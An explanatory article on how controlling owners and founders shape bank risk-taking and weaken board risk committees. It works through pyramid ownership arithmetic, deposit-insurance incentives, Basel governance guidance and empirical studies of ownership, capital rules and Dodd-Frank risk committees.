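# Bank risk governance under a controlling owner or founder

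## Who controls banks and what risk committees are for

A bank lends mostly borrowed money and only a small amount of its shareholders' own money, called equity. Depositors can usually withdraw their money at short notice, while the bank's loans run for years. Once losses use up the equity, they fall on depositors, other creditors or the public fund that insures deposits. Governments therefore care about how a bank makes decisions as well as how much equity it has. They expect a large bank to have a board risk committee, a group of directors that oversees the bank's risks, and a chief risk officer (CRO), the executive who measures those risks and can challenge the people who take them.

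The international model for both is *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), published by the Basel Committee, the global standard setter for bank supervision. It replaced guidance from 2010 and gave fuller instructions on how boards should oversee risk. Revisions since then have mostly reorganized existing guidance. The Committee's *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), a consultation paper from February of that year, proposed combining 76 guidance documents into a single collection, cutting their volume by about three quarters and adding no new expectations for banks. The draft governance chapter, *Corporate governance* (2026), draws on the 2015 principles and on a 1998 framework for internal controls. The Bank of Japan announced in November 2026 that the collection was final and that a technical amendment was out for comment.

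The Basel Committee's guidance ranks shareholders' interests below those of depositors, particularly at retail banks. This ranking matters for any bank with a dominant owner. The guidance is not law, because the Committee has no power to legislate, and national authorities write it into their own rules in different ways.

### From the board to the loan officer

Shareholders normally elect a bank's board of directors. The board selects the chief executive, approves the strategy and is ultimately responsible for the bank's soundness. Executive directors also help manage the bank, which distinguishes them from non-executive directors. The Basel Committee calls non-executive directors "independent" only if they are free of undue influence, including from politicians or owners. Some countries use two boards instead of one, with a supervisory board that has no executive functions overseeing the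 managers. The Committee does not recommend one structure over the other.

Boards control risk by deciding in advance how much the bank may take. A bank's risk capacity is the most risk it could bear given its capital, controls and regulatory constraints. Its risk appetite is the amount within that capacity that it is willing to take to carry out its business plan. The board approves a written risk appetite statement, which gives figures for matters such as earnings, capital and liquidity, and describes in words the risks that are hard to measure, such as reputational damage or money laundering. Risk limits then divide the total among business lines and types of risk.

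The board of an imaginary bank wants its capital to stay above a certain floor in a severe property slump. The chief risk officer's staff calculate that the bank can hold at most $20 billion of property loans to meet that goal. They allot $12 billion to the unit that lends to developers and $8 billion to the unit that sells mortgages. When the developers' unit reaches $12 billion, it must stop lending or obtain an exception. The risk staff must report any material exception to the board and keep monitoring the position.

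Banks divide this work among three groups of staff, which supervisors call the three lines of defence. The first is the business units, where the officer who makes a loan to a developer is responsible for judging it and managing it afterwards. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who earn no revenue. They measure the loan against the bank's limits, add it to the bank's other exposures and challenge it if they think it unsound. The third is the internal auditors, who later examine whether the lenders and risk staff did their jobs and are not allowed to help design or run the controls they inspect.

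The board risk committee receives the risk staff's reports. Under the draft chapter, every systemically important bank (one whose failure could damage the wider financial system) should have one, and the Committee strongly recommends one for other banks, depending on their size and risk. It has to be separate from the audit committee, which deals with the accounts and the auditors. Its chair should be an independent director who does not chair the board or any other committee. Most of its members should be independent, and some need experience of managing risk. The committee discusses the bank's risk strategies, reviews its risk policies at least once a year, follows breaches of limits and oversees the CRO. It makes recommendations on the bank's risk appetite, and the full board decides.

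Most provisions about the CRO are meant to keep the role independent of the business side. The CRO should not run a unit that earns revenue or hold a second post, such as chief financial officer or chief auditor. The CRO reports directly to the board or its risk committee and can meet the directors without any executive present. The board or its risk committee also approves the CRO's appointment, pay, budget and dismissal. Whether the CRO should sit on the bank's credit committee, which approves loans, is less clear, because a CRO who voted for a loan may later have to criticise it. The Basel Committee notes that some banks let the CRO veto loans on that committee but not approve them.

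These provisions are based on the assumption that the danger comes from management and staff rather than the board. They separate risk staff from lending staff, the finance department and the chief executive, and give them direct access to the board. A CRO who loses an argument with the chief executive can take it to the directors. Risk staff who disagree with the directors can turn only to the supervisor, so the strength of the arrangement depends on who the directors are and who appointed them.

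### Votes and losses

An owner's control rights in a bank are the share of the votes that the owner commands, directly or through other companies. Cash-flow rights are the share of the bank's profits and losses that falls on the owner. The two are equal for a person who holds ordinary shares in the bank directly. They differ when a company issues shares with extra votes, or when the owner holds the bank through a chain of other companies, which economists call a pyramid.

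Laeven and Levine (2008), in *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking*, give the standard way to calculate an owner's control rights and cash-flow rights in a bank. For control rights, they check that the owner controls each company in the ownership chain, then count the votes the last company holds in the bank. For cash-flow rights, they multiply the stakes along the chain. If an owner has several chains leading to the same bank, they add the results.

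Suppose that a founder owns 51 percent of company A, that A owns 51 percent of company B, and that B owns 51 percent of a bank. The founder's majority in A decides who runs A. Whoever runs A casts A's majority of votes in B, and whoever runs B casts 51 percent of the votes at the bank's shareholder meeting. The founder therefore has control rights of 51 percent, enough to carry any ordinary vote. The founder's cash-flow rights are

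0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.133,

or about 13 percent. The difference, about 38 percentage points, is the founder's excess control rights. If the bank's shareholders lose 100 million dollars, the loss spreads through the pyramid like this:

| Who bears the loss | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Other shareholders of the bank | 49.0 |
| Other shareholders of company B | 25.0 |
| Other shareholders of company A | 12.7 |
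| The founder | 13.3 |

The same arithmetic shows why investors worry about pyramids. If the bank overpays by 100 million dollars for a building the founder personally owns, the founder gains 100 million as the seller and loses about 13 million as a shareholder, for a net gain of about 87 million. A founder who held the 51 percent directly would lose 51 million as a shareholder, for a net gain of 49 million.

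Caprio, Laeven and Levine (2003), in *Governance and Bank Valuation*, tested this reasoning on share prices. They found that banks had higher stock market valuations when their controlling owner had larger cash-flow rights, and that the effect was greatest in countries where the law protects small shareholders poorly. That fits the idea that an owner with more to lose takes less out of the bank. But share prices measure a bank's value to shareholders, and depositors may see the same owner differently, because Laeven and Levine found that banks whose large owner had substantial cash-flow rights generally took more risk.

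A controlling owner is a person, family, company or state with enough votes to decide who sits on the board. Researchers cannot observe that power directly, so they use a threshold. Both studies count any shareholder with at least 10 percent of the votes as a controlling owner, because 10 percent is often enough when the other holdings are small. They call a bank without such a shareholder widely held. The threshold is low enough that a shareholder at the top of a chain of three 11 percent stakes would pass it with cash-flow rights of little more than a tenth of one percent. Whether that shareholder could choose the bank's directors would depend on how the other shareholders voted. Each study's conclusions also held with a threshold of 20 percent.

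### Who owns the largest banks

Until the early 2000s, researchers knew little about who controlled the world's banks. Caprio and colleagues built a database of bank ownership for 2001, covering up to ten of the largest listed banks in each of 44 countries, 244 banks in all. They used annual reports, stock exchange filings and commercial directories to trace shareholdings back to a person, a state or a company with no large owner of its own.

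In the average country, about a quarter of the banks were widely held and the other three quarters had a controlling owner. According to Levine's *Ownership & Governance of Banks*, a set of slides on the same data, families and individuals controlled 39 percent of the banks in the average country and states controlled 14 percent. Widely held financial institutions controlled another 7 percent, widely held companies outside finance 2 percent, and trusts, foundations and similar owners 14 percent. Families and individuals therefore controlled slightly more than half of the banks that had a controlling owner.

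Control varied widely between countries. In 14 of the 44 countries, controlling owners held more than half of the votes on average, far above the 10 percent threshold. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States, none or almost none of the large listed banks had a controlling owner. Law appears to explain part of the difference. Strong legal protection for small shareholders lets people safely hold a few shares in a bank that nobody dominates, and Levine concludes that widely held banks do not emerge without it. The countries with dispersed ownership are home to the financial centers of New York and London, so control would probably look less common in a count weighted by bank size than in the average across countries.

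Founders are much rarer than families. Levine reports a founder on the board at 3 percent of the banks, a founder's descendant at 14 percent, and a large shareholder of some kind at 35 percent. Most large banks are old, and by the time a bank ranks among the ten largest in its country, its founder has usually died or sold their stake. Founder-run banks, where the founder still leads or dominates decisions with or without a majority of the votes, are therefore a small part of this sample. They are probably more common among young, fast-growing banks, which a list of the largest incumbents tends to miss.

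The sample also covers only listed banks, so it leaves out those that a family or a government owns outright and may understate control. It is also 25 years old. Caprio and colleagues described ownership patterns as very stable, but in the 2008 crisis several governments became large shareholders in failing banks, including in the United Kingdom, which had been one of the clearest cases of dispersed ownership. A few percentage points either way would not change the broad finding that, in most of the countries in the sample, large banks usually had a controlling owner.

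### The owner above the board

The Basel Committee knows that many banks have such owners, but it deals with them briefly. It explains in a footnote to the draft chapter that shareholder rights are not the guidance's main concern, and it refers readers to the OECD's corporate governance principles. Its central demand is that directors serve the bank as a whole, whoever appointed them. If some shareholders can appoint directors, the board should make sure that those directors understand this duty. If a controlling shareholder selects them, the board "may wish to set out specific procedures or conduct periodic reviews" to help all directors do their job properly.

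This wording is weaker than that of the provisions on the CRO, where the Committee writes "should" and "must". It also leaves the remedy to the board, which at a controlled bank means people the owner selected. Other passages are stronger, though they too rely on directors. The nomination committee, which proposes new directors, should strive to keep any one person or small group from dominating the board in a way that harms the bank. Directors should check that deals with related parties, including owners and their other companies, are on terms that unrelated parties would accept. If the bank belongs to a larger banking group, its own board should adjust any group policy that would damage the bank's sound management.

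The Basel Committee applies the same principles to state-linked banks, which are those controlled by a national, regional or local government. It warns that a government that both owns and supervises a bank has a potential conflict of interest. Where that conflict exists, the Committee wants full administrative separation between the officials who act as owner and those who act as supervisor, to limit political interference.

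How much a risk committee can achieve depends on who controls the bank. At a widely held bank, each shareholder has too little at stake to study the loan book, and managers know far more about the bank than any shareholder does. The board watches the managers on the shareholders' behalf. If the chief executive wants to double lending to developers and the chief risk officer objects, the risk committee can take up the objection, and the board can overrule or replace the chief executive. The directors can do this without fearing for their seats, because no single shareholder has enough votes to remove them.

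A controlling owner has good reason to watch the managers and enough votes to remove them, so the problem the risk committee was meant to solve may be smaller than at a widely held bank. But if the owner plans to double the bank's lending and the chief risk officer objects, the objection goes to directors whom the owner elected and can remove at the next shareholder meeting. The independent directors are in much the same position, since they also need the owner's votes. The risk committee can still oversee everyone below the owner, but it is less able to restrain the owner, whose appetite for risk matters most.

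## How control changes the appetite for risk

Economists have three competing accounts of how a controlling owner affects a bank's appetite for risk. In the first, shareholders gain from taking risks with depositors' money, so an owner strong enough to direct the managers makes the bank riskier. In the second, an owner whose fortune is in the bank runs it cautiously. In the third, an owner with many votes but a small share of the losses may gain most by drawing money out of the bank, even if that makes the bank less safe.

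The accounts can be tested against each other because each depends on a different quantity. Gambling should increase with the owner's cash-flow rights, caution with the share of the owner's wealth that is in the bank, and extraction with excess control rights. The first two quantities can differ widely, since a billionaire can own half of a small bank and lose little of their wealth if it fails.

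### A bet at the insurer's expense

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they put into a bank. Suppose a bank has 5 of its owner's money and 95 of insured deposits, on which it pays no interest. It can buy a safe asset that will pay 102, or a gamble that will pay either 125 or 70 with equal odds. Depositors get their 95 first, and the owner keeps whatever remains. If the investment pays less than 95, the deposit insurer makes up the difference.

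| Outcome | Asset pays | Owner receives | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe asset | 102 | 7 | 0 |
| Gamble succeeds | 125 | 30 | 0 |
| Gamble fails | 70 | 0 | 25 |
| Gamble, on average | 97.5 | 15 | 12.5 |

The gamble costs 100 and pays 97.5 on average, so nobody who had to bear all of the losses would choose it for the money. It still raises the bank owner's average payoff from 7 to 15. The insurer's expected loss is 12.5. Of that, 8 goes to the owner, and the other 4.5 is the value lost when the bank picks an asset worth 97.5 over one worth 102.

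Deposit insurance makes the bet attractive because insured depositors have no reason to charge for the risk. Uninsured depositors who expected the gamble would demand a promise of 120, because an even chance of 120 or 70 averages 95. The owner would then receive 5 or nothing, an average of 2.5, and would prefer the safe asset. This deterrent fails if the bank can take deposits at the low rate and then switch to the gamble, so limited liability creates some temptation even without insurance.

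A manager who owns no shares sees the choice differently, because success adds nothing to a fixed salary, while failure means losing the job and having skills that may be worth little at another bank. Small shareholders would like the manager to gamble but have little reason to insist. A holder of 0.1 percent of the shares gains 0.008 on average from the switch, too little to pay for a campaign against the management. A holder of half the shares gains 4 and probably has enough votes to make the manager switch.

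On this account, managers are cautious and owners are reckless. The rules on risk committees and CROs are based on nearly the opposite assumption. Each view can be right about different banks, because managers paid in shares or options have incentives closer to those of shareholders. Luc Laeven makes this qualification in a column for the economic policy website VoxEU, but adds that bank managers often hold little of their bank's stock.

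### Owners with something to protect

The owner in the example looks only at averages. That suits an investor with small stakes in many companies, where good and bad luck tend to cancel out. An owner whose whole fortune is the 5 invested in the bank faces a coin toss between 30 and ruin, and may well prefer a certain 7.

Even an owner who looks only at average payoffs may want the bank to survive. Suppose that staying in business is worth F to the owner, on top of this year's payoff, because of future profits, the prestige of the position or a wish to pass the bank on to children. The safe asset is then worth 7 + F. The gamble is worth 15 + F/2, because the bank fails half the time and the owner then loses F. The owner prefers the safe asset if F is greater than 16, which is more than three times the bank's equity. Staying in business could be worth that much to a family that means to keep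 a profitable bank with loyal customers. It is probably worth less if the bank has poor prospects, so an owner who was careful for decades may start to gamble when the business declines.

An owner at the top of a pyramid, with many votes and a small share of the losses, has a third option, which is to extract money from the bank. The bank can overpay for the owner's property, employ the owner's relatives, or lend to insiders on easy terms. These transfers make the bank less safe even if its remaining assets become no riskier, because they reduce the profits and equity that absorb losses. The owner may also put money back when the bank is in trouble (economists call this propping), because a failed bank has nothing left to extract.

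### The evidence from 48 countries

Laeven and Levine carried out the best-known test of these ideas. They collected data on 296 banks, taking up to ten of the largest listed banks in each of 48 countries. In the average country, these banks together held over 80 percent of banking assets. The cash-flow rights of each bank's largest owner averaged 27 percent in 2001, counting widely held banks as zero.

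Their main measure of risk is the z-score. A bank becomes insolvent when its losses exceed its equity, which happens when its return on assets (ROA) falls below minus its ratio of equity to assets (CAR). The z-score is the distance between the bank's average return and that point, in standard deviations of the return:

z = (ROA + CAR) / σ(ROA)

A bank has a z-score of (1 + 8) / 0.5 = 18 if it earns 1 percent on its assets on average, has equity of 8 percent of assets, and has a standard deviation of returns of 0.5 percentage points. Laeven and Levine calculated z-scores from accounts for 1996 to 2001 and took the natural logarithm, because a few very high scores would otherwise dominate. The logarithm of 18 is 2.9, close to their sample's average of about 2.8. The score is better for ranking banks than for estimating how often they fail, because bank losses are more extreme than a normal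 distribution implies. Under that distribution, a bank with a score of 18 would practically never fail.

They then ran regressions of this form:

log z = α × (bank characteristics) + β × (cash-flow rights) + γ × (national rules) + error

A negative β means that banks whose largest owner has more at stake are riskier. In the simplest version, which controls only for the bank's recent revenue growth, β was about −1.5. A one-standard-deviation rise in cash-flow rights, 28 percentage points, therefore went with a fall of 0.42 in the log z-score. That is a drop of about a third in the z-score itself, from 18 to 12 for the bank in the example. The size of the effect depended heavily on the method:

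| Version of the regression | Banks | β | Change in z-score for a one-standard-deviation rise in cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest version | 268 | −1.47 | −34% |
| Controls for national rules and bank characteristics | 209 | −0.95 | −23% |
| Country fixed effects | 268 | −0.62 | −16% |
| Instrumental variable | 265 | −3.12 | −58% |
| Risk measured in 2002–2004 | 192 | −0.66 | −17% |

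Adding country fixed effects, which limit the comparison to banks in the same country, reduced β by more than half. A large part of the original association therefore came from differences between countries. Indonesia, Thailand and Canada may account for some of it. In Indonesia and Thailand, the average log z-scores were 0.72 and 0.46, and the largest owners had average cash-flow rights of 75 and 52 percent. In Canada, the score was 3.80 and no bank had a large owner. Indonesia and Thailand had also just been through the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, which would have lowered their banks' scores under any owner. Laeven and Levine reran the test dropping one country at a time and the results held, but that would not remove a problem common to several countries.

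They report that the estimate with fixed effects is significant at the 6 percent level, but their working paper gives an estimate of 0.62 with a standard error of 0.39, which suggests weaker significance. The within-country evidence points to more risk under large owners but does not rule out an effect of zero.

Timing is a more awkward problem, because the study measured ownership in 2001 but risk over the six years up to then. After the Asian crisis, governments took over failing banks, and by 2001 the state controlled more than half of the sampled banks in both Indonesia and Thailand, according to Caprio and colleagues. Losses may be the reason those banks had a large owner. Laeven and Levine partly answer this objection. Their results did not change when they accounted for state-controlled banks or for recent government intervention. They also found that ownership was very stable between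 2001 and 2005 at 200 of the banks, though those years came after the takeovers. The version that measures risk in 2002–2004 does measure ownership before risk, but it omits banks that had merged or failed and has no country fixed effects.

The instrumental variable was meant to deal with reverse causation in general. An instrument affects ownership and is related to risk only through ownership. Laeven and Levine used the average cash-flow rights at the other banks in the same country, reasoning that one bank's troubles would not change who owns its competitors. The estimated effect doubled. But a crisis or a weak legal system can affect all the banks in a country at once, and using this instrument brings back the national differences that fixed effects remove, so the larger estimate deserves less weight than the smaller one.

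They also tried two other instruments, the year the bank was founded and whether its founder sat on the board, with similar results. The second is valid only if founders affect risk solely through the size of their stake. Anyone who thinks founders run banks differently from other large owners will reject that assumption, and very few of the banks had a founder on the board.

Laeven and Levine tested whether very large stakes make owners cautious and found no evidence that they do. If large stakes had this effect, risk would rise with cash-flow rights up to some point and then level off or fall, but neither a squared term nor a marker for above-median stakes made a significant difference. Controlling for a founder or founder's descendant on the board did not change the results either. These tests are indirect, since the researchers had no data on the owners' other wealth, and they describe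 the link between ownership and risk as an initial, descriptive finding. Large listed banks with powerful owners were probably somewhat riskier on average, by an amount closer to a sixth of the z-score than a third, but the study cannot establish how much of the difference the owners caused.

The association between cash-flow rights and risk also depended on the law. It was strong in countries where small shareholders had few legal rights, and it disappeared where they scored 5, the highest in the sample, on an index of those rights. Laeven and Levine suggest that well-protected small shareholders can press managers to serve shareholders without the help of a dominant owner. If so, good shareholder law would lead widely held banks to take risks more like controlled ones, which would expose depositors to more risk. The same laws may instead restrain the controlling owner, and the regression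 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why stricter capital rules can go with more risk

Capital rules require a bank to fund more of its assets with equity, so that its shareholders have more to lose. In the example, when the bank has equity of 10 and deposits of 90, the owner still prefers the gamble, which leaves shareholders with 17.5 on average, compared with 12 from the safe asset. When equity reaches 21, the two choices are worth the same on average, because the safe asset leaves shareholders with 23 and the gamble leaves them with 46 or nothing. A high enough requirement would remove the temptation to gamble, and even a lower one reduces the insurer's loss when the bank fails.

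Laeven and Levine found that this worked at widely held banks. They used an index of how strict each country's capital rules were, and let its effect vary with the largest owner's cash-flow rights. At a widely held bank, a one-standard-deviation increase in strictness went with a fall in risk of 0.3 standard deviations. Where the largest owner had cash-flow rights of 50 percent, the same increase went with a rise in risk of 0.2 standard deviations. Their coefficients imply that the effect changes sign at

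0.257 / 0.773 = 0.33,

or cash-flow rights of about one third. The average in the sample was only slightly lower, so for many of these banks stricter rules made little difference in either direction.

One explanation is the owner's return on equity. In the example, the safe asset earns a profit of 2 on equity of 5, a return of 40 percent, and a fairly cautious owner might be content with that. If the rules then require equity of 10, the same profit is a return of 20 percent. The owner can accept the lower return or look for riskier assets to restore it. A salaried manager at a widely held bank has no such return to restore, so the bank keeps the same assets and has more equity to absorb losses.

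The rules also do not specify who must supply the additional equity. A controlling owner can raise it from other investors while keeping enough votes to run the bank. The owner then still chooses the risks but has no more to lose than before. Goetz, Laeven and Levine (2025), in *Do bank insiders impede equity issuances?*, observe that policymakers still largely ignore who provides a bank's capital.

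Two other policies showed a similar pattern. Deposit insurance had no significant association with risk at widely held banks, but it was associated with more risk where an owner had 50 percent of the cash-flow rights. The gambling account predicts this, since the insurance provides the subsidy and only a powerful owner can exploit it. Rules that keep banks out of businesses such as insurance and securities were also associated with more risk under such an owner, perhaps because they too make ownership less profitable.

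These interactions are harder to explain away than the basic association between ownership and risk. A banking crisis could produce that association by weakening banks and concentrating their ownership, but it would not obviously make capital rules work in opposite directions at different banks. Still, the rules vary only between countries, and about 40 countries had the necessary data. The index also measures how strict the rules are, not how much capital a bank holds. Zhang, Quinn and Sheenan (2025), in *Ownership dynamics, risk and regulation in Chinese banking*, studied 231 Chinese banks from 2010 to 2019 and found that higher regulatory capital reduced credit risk. They too found that the effect of the Basel III international capital rules depended on who owned the bank.

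Laeven suggests in a VoxEU column that supervisors with limited staff could spend more of their time on owner-controlled banks. Governments could also consider double liability, under which the shareholders of a failed bank must pay a further sum equal to the par value of their shares. If the par value in the example is 5, the failed gamble costs the owner an additional 5, and the average payoff falls from 15 to 12.5, which is still more than 7. The extra liability would have to exceed 16 to deter this owner, although 5 would be enough to discourage a less lopsided bet. Laeven accepts that the measure would make bank equity more expensive and reduce lending.

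### When the owner's votes exceed the owner's losses

The studies disagree most directly about excess control rights, the amount by which an owner's voting rights exceed their cash-flow rights. Saghi-Zedek and Tarazi (2015), in *Excess control rights, financial crisis and bank profitability and risk*, examined 788 European banks from 2002 to 2010. Banks whose controlling owner had excess control rights were riskier before and after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, but not during it. This pattern was especially strong at family-controlled banks. Laeven and Levine had included the same measure in their regressions and found no significant effect on risk.

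The two results may both be correct, because the studies covered different banks. Laeven and Levine's sample had 92 banks from 16 western European countries, all listed and among the largest in their country. The other study's 788 banks must include many smaller ones, which analysts and journalists watch less closely. An owner could more easily take money out of one of these without attracting attention.

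The studies also cover different periods. If excess control rights increase risk in ordinary years but not in a crisis, averaging over both will weaken the measured effect. Laeven and Levine calculated one z-score for each bank for all of 1996–2001, including the Asian crisis. Saghi-Zedek and Tarazi could separate the crisis from the years around it.

Votes and cash-flow rights are also highly correlated in Laeven and Levine's data, because most owners with many votes have large stakes. The two differ greatly for only a few owners, so their effects are hard to separate in a regression. The finding is better read as a failure to detect an effect than as evidence that none exists.

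Propping, in which an owner supports the bank in a bad year, could explain the pause during the crisis. An owner who expects to keep profiting from control has a reason to provide this support, and an owner with a group of other companies has the means. Another possible explanation is that mortgage losses and the disappearance of short-term funding in 2007 and 2008 hit banks of every kind, making differences between owners hard to detect. Government rescues would have had the same effect. Propping would benefit depositors, but it depends on the rest of the group being healthy when the bank is not.

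The bank share prices studied by Caprio and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on extraction. In a country with no legal protection for small shareholders, a one-standard-deviation increase in the controlling owner's cash-flow rights was associated with a rise of 0.42 in the ratio of market to book equity value, or 31 percent of the average ratio. In a country with strong protection, scoring 4 on an index of shareholders' legal rights, the same increase was associated with a fall of 0.21. Investors apparently see little benefit in a large owner's stake when the law protects them. Strict capital rules and powerful supervisors had no detectable effect on valuations.

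Caprio and colleagues also tested the gap between votes and cash-flow rights and again found no significant effect. This adds little to the other null result because the two samples contain largely the same banks. The valuations also cannot separate honesty from risk-taking, because in the example, switching to the gamble more than doubles the value of the owner's claim but reduces the value of the bank as a whole.

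### Differences between owners

These studies all treat owners with the same stake as more or less interchangeable. Bellardini, Murro and Previtali (2024), in *Measuring the risk appetite of bank-controlling shareholders*, tried to measure how much owners differ. They studied 76 listed banks in the eurozone and the United Kingdom from 2008 to 2017. They assigned each of a bank's largest shareholders the risk weight that international capital rules would give to a loan to that shareholder. A highly rated asset manager might get 20 percent, and the weights went up to 150 percent. They then multiplied each shareholder's stake by its weight and added up the results.

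Banks whose largest owner had a higher weight were more profitable and had less capital. A 10 percentage point increase in the weight was associated with a return on assets 0.19 percentage points higher, against an average of only 0.34 percent, and a ratio of highest-quality capital to risk-weighted assets about 0.33 percentage points lower, against an average of 13.6 percent. Higher profits and less capital fit the owner in the example, but these banks seem to have been safer, perhaps because steady profits can also absorb losses. They had higher z-scores, and for the same increase in the weight, investors charged about 59 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) less to insure their debt against default.

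The result for z-scores disappeared in two of the further checks, while the one for default insurance held in both. One of these checks added executive pay and the number of directors on the board risk committee. The committee's size, which is little guide to what it does, had no significant association with profitability, capital or any of the measures of risk.

A bigger difficulty is that the weights rely on credit ratings, which describe an owner's ability to repay a loan. Someone with poor credit may still dislike risk. Every individual in the study gets a weight of 75 percent, regardless of wealth or temperament. Among the shareholders of the Spanish bank Santander at the end of 2017, Ana Botín, the bank's chair and the latest of several generations of her family to lead it, got 75 percent, while BlackRock, an investment manager, got 20 percent. In practice the index largely distinguishes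 people and unrated companies from well-rated institutions. Read that way, the study suggests that banks owned by people were more profitable, had less capital and were less likely to default than banks owned by institutions. It also found that banks with more concentrated ownership had lower z-scores and paid more for default insurance, in line with Laeven and Levine.

Botín's holding also shows why cautious owners are so hard to find in the data. Her 79 million shares made up 0.49 percent of the bank. A stake of that size can be a large part of a personal fortune and still be close to zero in a regression on cash-flow rights. Sullivan and Spong (2007), in *Manager wealth concentration, ownership structure, and risk in commercial banks*, studied the missing variable, which is how much of their own wealth insiders had in the bank. The review by Bellardini and colleagues lists the 2007 article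 among those in which insider ownership went with a lower risk of default, but it also cites others that found the opposite.

The best evidence that family-owned banks are prudent comes from another study that Bellardini and colleagues summarize. Barry and colleagues (2011) studied 249 European banks from 1999 to 2005, dividing their owners into five groups. When shares moved from institutional investors to individuals and families, the bank's assets became less risky and its risk of default fell. At listed banks, however, changes in ownership made no difference. Barry and colleagues' explanation is that the stock market pushes listed banks towards similar levels of risk whoever owns them. Laeven and Levine studied only listed banks, so they could have missed careful families.

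Research outside banking is more favourable to family control. GARP, a professional association of risk managers, reviewed some of it in September 2026. Italian listed companies under family control had smaller stock market losses than similar companies in the first wave of Covid-19, especially if a family member was chief executive. The usual explanation is that families plan over longer periods and look after their staff, suppliers and customers. GARP notes that family companies also carry more risk specific to the owner. The comparison with banks is imperfect because a manufacturer's lenders have no deposit insurance, so they charge more interest if the company is reckless.

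Banks that have stayed in one family for a century are a biased sample of family ownership, because families that made ruinous bets have generally lost their banks. The surviving banks show that an owner can be patient for generations, but not how often a supervisor who approves a new family owner will get a patient one. Saghi-Zedek and Tarazi found family banks to be riskier where the family's votes exceeded its share of the losses, so the structure of a family's holding and the amount of its own wealth at stake are better guides to risk than family ownership itself.

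## The risk committee when the owner elects the board

Suppose a bank has 11 directors, five of whom form its risk committee, and one owner holds 51 percent of the votes. The owner wants to double the bank's lending to property developers. The committee should examine the plan before the board votes, but the owner can influence every stage of that review, from the choice of directors to the treatment of a member who objects.

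### From nomination to dissent

At a widely held company, independent directors usually choose the board candidates. US stock exchanges require this of most listed companies, but Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, note that the exchanges exempt any company in which one person, group or firm has more than half of the votes. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors either. As a partial safeguard in Sweden, representatives of the three to five largest shareholders typically propose the candidates, and at least one of these representatives must be independent of the largest owner.

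Shareholders normally vote on each board seat separately, so an owner with 51 percent of the votes can fill every seat. The new board then decides which directors sit on the risk committee and who chairs it. The owner's allies can use this power to keep a sceptical director from overseeing the bank's property loans without removing that director from the board.

The committee's chair only partly controls the agenda. In 2017, researchers interviewed risk committee chairs at 14 listed banks and savings institutions in the United States, where dominant owners are rare among large banks. The chairs said regulatory matters, such as inspections and stress tests (simulations of a severe downturn), took up about half of meeting time. An owner cannot easily remove these items, but they leave less time for the lending plan. The owner can also settle the plan privately with the chief executive and bring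 it to the committee late, when changing it would be awkward.

The committee gets most of its information from the CRO. The American chairs spoke to their CROs between meetings without the chief executive, and none described a chief executive who tried to prevent it. At a controlled bank, the chair and CRO can also talk without the chief executive, but the CRO is still not independent of the owner, because the owner can remove the directors who have the power to dismiss the CRO.

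The risk committee has little power to block decisions. At the American banks, its charter typically made it responsible for overseeing risk policies and limits, and left risk management to executives. Under the Basel Committee's guidance, the risk committee makes recommendations to the full board, which decides. Even if all five members oppose the lending plan, the other six directors can approve it.

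Company law gives independent directors a stronger role when the owner is on the other side of a deal, such as when the owner sells the bank a building. In Italy, an independent committee of the board must approve significant deals of this kind. Portugal's Banco Espírito Santo also had a committee for them before it collapsed in 2014. Doubling the bank's property loans is not such a deal, because every shareholder gains or loses in proportion to their shares.

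Even for deals with the owner, courts have doubted whether approval by directors the owner chose is worth much. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts decided in 2014 that an owner buying out the other shareholders can avoid a full review of the deal's fairness only if a majority of those shareholders also consent. Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, had earlier compared the owner to an 800-pound gorilla who wants the rest of the bananas, and the independent directors to "little chimpanzees". Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025), in *How to Control Controller Conflicts*, argue that the same doubt should apply whenever the owner's interests conflict with those of other investors, since the same owner elects the same directors. Delaware's legislature instead decided in 2025 that approval by independent directors is enough, except in buyouts.

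A member who keeps objecting may lose their seat. Removing a director mid-term usually takes a special shareholder meeting, so it is simpler for the owner to wait until the term ends and nominate someone else. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite Dole Food, whose controlling shareholder openly threatened a director for opposing a deal. They add that an owner with good lawyers would give some other reason for removing a director, and that directors know how much they depend on the owner even if nobody mentions it.

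Directors can also hope for rewards. Lin (2019) found in *Beyond Beholden* that owners often give nominally independent directors senior jobs or board seats at other companies they control. The potential rewards depend on how many companies the owner controls and how far the owner alone makes the decisions. A family with a bank and 20 other companies therefore has more to offer than a founder who owns only the bank.

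The committee can still be useful. Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that professional pride, integrity and legal duties also affect how directors behave, and they cite research from Korea, Taiwan, India and China suggesting that independent directors can raise share values at controlled companies. US regulators review the minutes of risk committee meetings, and most of the 14 chairs met the regulators without the chief executive. If the six other directors overrule the committee on the property loans, the supervisor can still read its objection, and putting that objection on record may be the committee's most useful contribution at a controlled bank.

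### The American mandate

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee by July 2015. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a CRO by January 2015. Because the Act required committees even at banks that didn't want them, researchers could come closer to measuring the committees' effect. Simply comparing banks with and without committees would not show this effect, because banks with complicated risks are more likely to want one.

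*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) tests in two ways whether risk committees make banks safer. It first compares banks that had no committee when the law passed with banks that already had one, before and after the first group complied. If committees make banks safer, risk should have fallen more in the first group. It then compares banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, among those with no committee in 2010 and assets between $3 billion and $17 billion. Too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to make this second comparison for chief risk officers (CROs).

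*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes the results. The data cover 2005 to 2018, and the five measures of risk range from the volatility of a bank's share price to its bad loans. Across 120 versions of the test, having a committee or CRO was associated with significantly lower risk in 3 percent, significantly higher risk in 14 percent and no significant difference in 83 percent. If the tests used the conventional 5 percent significance level, chance alone would produce about 2.5 percent in each direction, so the 3 percent is close to what we would expect if committees had no effect. The 14 percent is more than chance would suggest, but the tests use the same banks and overlap heavily, so it is weak evidence that committees do harm.

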